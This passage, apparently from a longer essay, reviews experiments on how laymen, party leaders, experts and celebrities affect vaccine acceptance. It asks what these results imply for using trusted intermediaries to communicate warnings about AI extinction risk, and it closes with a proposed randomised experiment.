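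The laymen were most effective with men who had never had a flu vaccine. In this group, the intention to have one was 47 per cent higher among those who saw a layman than among those who saw a doctor. Alsan and Eichmeyer suggest that doctors seem more qualified but also more socially distant, which can make them less credible to people who have little trust in medicine. In terms of vigilance theory, a layman may seem less competent but more benevolent.

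The experiment also included videos in which a White actor dressed as a doctor acknowledged that the medical community might have broken people's trust. This acknowledgment led Black viewers to rate the message somewhat more highly, but it did not clearly increase vaccination. Similarly, people might rate an AI executive's warning more highly if the executive admits to a conflict of interest, but still not change what they do.

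A layman can recommend a flu vaccine more easily than he can warn of extinction. The script cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and gave figures for how well the vaccine works, and the actor said that he had the vaccine every year. He was therefore vouching for an authority, asserting the claim, giving reasons and setting an example, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of these mattered. Someone who has a vaccine gives their neighbours some evidence that it is safe, but nobody can set a similar example to show that AI is dangerous.

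### Endorsements from party leaders

Republicans were more reluctant than Democrats to be vaccinated against COVID-19, so several teams tested whether Republican leaders could persuade them. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans a vaccine endorsement from either Republican or Democratic politicians. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0 per cent higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7 per cent higher than a group who saw a neutral message. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement became less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

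The endorsement's effect seemed to work through participants' sense of what Republican politicians wanted them to do. This kind of analysis cannot prove a cause, but it suggests that the endorsement may have worked partly through loyalty. A person can follow a leader's wishes without becoming more confident that a vaccine is safe. The distinction matters for AI because a warning is meant to change what people believe, and most of them have no action to take in response.

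*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found a large effect in a small sample of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those shown a video of Donald Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85 per cent more likely than the comparison group to say "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to have it.

Larger studies were less encouraging. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, the researchers asked people how likely they would be to accept a safe and effective one, and varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement reduced the share likely to accept it by about 9 percentage points, putting off Democrats and attracting only strong Republicans.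 An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, the drop in acceptance and the partisan division caused by Trump's endorsement disappeared.

By the spring of 2021, an endorsement from Joe Biden lowered intention to get vaccinated by about 10 points among people who were still unvaccinated, and one from Barack Obama lowered it by about 11, even though many of these people were Democrats. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. The researchers suggest that these Democrats may have had weak ties to their party, or that people took any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. People who reason in the second way assume that a sound product doesn't need famous supporters.

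Timing may explain some of the conflict between studies. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial from April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. According to the paper, more favourable studies had asked about a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020, whereas by April half of American adults had been vaccinated and the rest had firmer objections. An endorsement may work better before an issue becomes a matter of party loyalty. Concern about AI extinction has already risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

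*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports the most ambitious test. In October 2021, the researchers spent almost $100,000 to show YouTube users in randomly chosen counties a 27-second video of Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine on Fox News. Trump and Fox were "counter-stereotypical" messengers, meaning the audience would not expect them to take that side, because both had questioned how serious the pandemic was.

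Larsen and colleagues estimate that the campaign led to about 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or 104,000 in all, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. But the estimate is very uncertain. If the campaign had done nothing, chance alone would have produced an increase at least this large about one time in ten. The result was weaker still when the researchers gave larger counties more weight. The response was larger in counties where support for Trump was weaker. This fits poorly with the idea that the video worked because viewers trusted him, although the researchers could not see which residents got vaccinated.

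The model gives one reason to expect an unlikely messenger to do well. Someone who has played down a danger for years would be unlikely to exaggerate it now, so *a*, the probability that they would give the warning if they were unreliable, is low. If a hearer's trust in the intermediary is 90 per cent and *a* is 0.1, the extinction warning raises belief from 2 to 65 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when *a* is 0.5. Trust in the intermediary falls only to 64 per cent. A politician known for opposing AI regulation would fit this description better than a lifelong campaigner.

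### Endorsements compared with facts

In Baxter-King and colleagues' experiments, facts increased willingness to get a booster more than politicians' names did. Telling vaccinated people that cases were expected to surge in winter and that boosters protect against severe disease raised the share likely to get one by more than 8 percentage points. The increase was similar among Republicans and Democrats. Other pieces of information had almost no effect, and none clearly divided the parties.

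The researchers' distinction between endorsements and information is somewhat blurred, because the text about the winter surge attributed its warning to doctors and researchers and its advice on boosters to the CDC. In two other experiments, the researchers labelled one policy on masks as the CDC's recommendation. This raised support for the policy by 6 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other, again with no difference between the parties. The CDC's name is a kind of endorsement too, so the results may show both that people respond to facts and that they prefer a technical authority to a politician.

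Expert endorsement is not dependable either. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, asked people what worried them about COVID-19 vaccines and sent them messages addressing those worries. A majority of the medical experts they consulted had endorsed each message. About ten days after the last message, participants were no more likely than a comparison group to have had the vaccine or to intend to, and they did not think more highly of its benefits. These results contrast with those of a similar experiment in Italy.

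The British result gives reason to doubt that combining explanation with authority will work. The messages answered objections people had raised, and experts endorsed them, but they still failed. The ten-day wait made this a harder test than most, because participants had time to forget the messages and less reason to give the answer the researchers wanted.

Telling people what experts agree on has also had mixed results. Larsen and colleagues cite a campaign by Vojtěch Bartoš and others that told Czech citizens how many doctors supported the vaccine and had some positive effects. Alsan and Eichmeyer cite an experiment by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales in which ordinary Americans did not change their beliefs after being told what academic economists agreed on. Patients rely on doctors all their lives, but few people have ever tested an economist's advice. AI researchers are probably closer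 to economists in this respect.

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than vaccination is, because the danger is large, mostly in the future, and hard for ordinary people to check. Even with climate change, an explanation can improve how people receive a message without changing what they want done, as in Kim's experiment on Miami's climate.

### Reach and belief

A famous intermediary can bring a warning to millions of people, which is valuable even if none of them trusts the intermediary more than the original expert. But the number of people who see or share a warning is weak evidence of how many believe it.

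Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, measured both in Indonesia. They recruited 46 celebrities and organisations, whose Twitter accounts had more than 11 million followers between them, and used those accounts to send messages promoting childhood vaccination in 2015 and 2016. The Ministry of Health approved every message, and the researchers randomised which account sent which message and when.

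The experiment used a quirk of Twitter to separate a celebrity's reach from the effect of the celebrity's name. When someone passed on a message, their followers could see who had written it but not everyone who had passed it along. People further down the chain therefore saw the celebrity's name if the celebrity had written the message, but a student's name if the celebrity had only passed on the student's message. People liked or shared messages 72 per cent more often when they could see that a celebrity had written them.

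Celebrities' followers were also three times as likely to like or share a message the celebrity had written as one the celebrity had passed on from an ordinary user. This fits the view that speakers gain influence by committing themselves to a claim, but fans may simply prefer to share a celebrity's own words.

Naming a medical source made people 27 per cent less likely to share a message. Alatas and colleagues mention that a message with a source may seem less new, which is a simpler explanation than that evidence makes a claim less credible. People may share something because it is surprising or flattering to pass on, rather than because they are sure it is true, so sharing may not measure belief.

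The researchers telephoned some of the celebrities' followers between two rounds of messages to find out what they believed. About 15 extra messages in a follower's feed made the person 21 per cent more likely to know the campaign's slogan, but only 4 per cent more likely to know that Indonesian vaccines were made in the country, which 58 per cent of the whole sample knew. Knowledge of three other facts did not improve. Followers reported more recent vaccinations among their neighbours, friends and relatives. The messages had no clear effect on followers' own decisions about vaccination, although the survey was too small to rule out a substantial one.

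Some people learned that the vaccines were halal, or permitted under Islamic law, which answered an objection that many Indonesians might have had. But the celebrities had a larger effect on whether people had heard of the campaign than on what they knew about vaccines.

Larsen and colleagues' figures show the same gap. YouTube displayed their advertisement 11.6 million times, to about 6 million people. Only 12 per cent of viewers in the average county watched all 27 seconds, and the researchers estimate that it took 116 showings to produce one vaccination. A campaign on AI that reported millions of views would need to survey its audience before claiming to have persuaded anyone.

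### Would the results carry over to AI?

These audiences found vaccination much less implausible than a sceptic finds human extinction. Most people know someone who has had a vaccine. In October 2020, about two-thirds of Americans who saw no endorsement said they would probably accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Nearly half the men in Alsan and Eichmeyer's sample were completely unwilling to have the flu vaccine, but someone can refuse a vaccine because it seems pointless or unpleasant without finding its benefits absurd.

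In the model, an endorser who could make an ordinary claim almost certain would still leave one that seems absurd unlikely. If trusted messengers sometimes fail to persuade people to take a familiar vaccine, they will probably struggle more to convince people who are sure that software cannot kill everyone.

But 63 per cent of Americans told pollsters that there is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. For them, a warning from someone they trust may work more like an ordinary health message. It may even meet less resistance than vaccine messages did in 2021, because most unvaccinated people had by then heard the case for the vaccine many times and rejected it, whereas few people have firm views about AI. It is also easier to say you believe a warning than to have an injection.

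This ease is a weakness if the aim is to change more than what people say. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people often join a religious group because they like its members or its way of life, and adopt its doctrines later. A religious leader who warned about AI might similarly instill only a reflective belief, with the congregation agreeing that extinction is possible because of who else believes it, but not changing what they expect to happen.

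Different intermediaries are also credible about different parts of the warning. A religious leader can speak with authority on whether humanity should take such a risk, but has no special knowledge of how large the risk is. A retired general can explain from experience how automated systems fail or how orders go wrong, which supports one premise of the argument. A journalist can examine the experts' evidence and report where they disagree. Each would be more credible on that part than on the prediction of extinction as a whole.

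Political leaders are the riskiest choice of intermediary. Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that authorities do better when they are not openly political, and an endorsement from one party's leader could turn the subject into a test of party loyalty. Leaders can also be intermediaries for the opposite message, as President Trump was when he called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Any supporters who already doubted that AI was dangerous would have found his claim plausible.

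The evidence on AI itself is limited. In Engagious' focus groups, the warnings that left conservatives unmoved all came from men who run AI companies, so the result does not show how conservatives would react to a warning from a pastor or an officer they respect.

### When an intermediary should help

An intermediary should help most when distrust of the expert is the main obstacle. A hearer who thinks extinction is quite possible, but suspects the people warning about it are selling something, needs only a reason to believe they are honest. Raising trust in the expert from 0.3 to 0.72 lifts belief from 44 to 72 per cent if the hearer's prior is 30 per cent, but by only 7 percentage points if the prior is 2 per cent.

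When people find the claim itself implausible, an intermediary should explain it before vouching for it or asserting it. The best person to do this may be someone who knows what the audience already believes and can start from there. A mechanic talking to other mechanics could begin with machines that followed their instructions exactly and still caused an accident, which would be more useful than repeating a famous scientist's estimate.

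Hearers should trust the intermediary less after the warning if they think it is less likely to be true than an unreliable person is to give it. The loss of trust could be severe among people who find extinction absurd and hear such warnings constantly. It may also carry over to other subjects, as it did in the experiment where a speaker's surprising medical claim made his next claim less persuasive. For example, a doctor who warns her patients about AI might find it harder to persuade them to take their medication.

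Repeated warnings could make this worse. Sperber and colleagues describe experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys stopped acting on alarm calls from an individual that had given a series of false ones. The monkeys may simply learn to treat the calls as noise. People who hear a priest warn of extinction every week, and see nothing happen, might similarly learn to ignore him, even though the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about a danger years away.

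An intermediary can risk less credibility by making a weaker claim, such as that some leading researchers think AI could kill everyone and that their reasons are worth hearing. Few people would find this hard to believe, and anyone can check it. But it leaves listeners to decide whether those researchers are right, so it works only if the explanation that follows is good.

### An experiment that would decide

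Researchers could test these ideas by first asking people how likely they think extinction from AI is, and whom they trust on matters outside politics. Some weeks later, each participant would receive one of the following, chosen at random:

- an expert's warning on its own
- the same warning, with someone the participant trusts vouching for the expert
- the trusted person making the claim in their own name
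- the trusted person explaining the argument without asking to be believed
- two trusted people who reached the conclusion separately
- two trusted people who both cite the same expert
- a message of equal length about something else.

The researchers would then measure participants' belief in the claim and their trust in the expert and the intermediary, and repeat the questions a month or two later. They should also offer participants a chance to give up something, such as part of their payment, so that the study measures more than agreement.

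If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 565 people in each group, or roughly 4,000 altogether. The earlier studies of news stories about AI had groups of 50.

If the Bayesian account is right, vouching and asserting should work much better on people who already find extinction plausible, and should damage the intermediary's reputation among those who do not. Explaining should persuade more of the doubters and do less damage to the intermediary's reputation. Two people who cite the same expert should do little better than one. Dual-process models suggest that a trusted name works mainly as a cue for people who cannot assess the argument. If so, it should raise belief among doubters too, and a second name should help even if the two people did not reach their conclusions independently.
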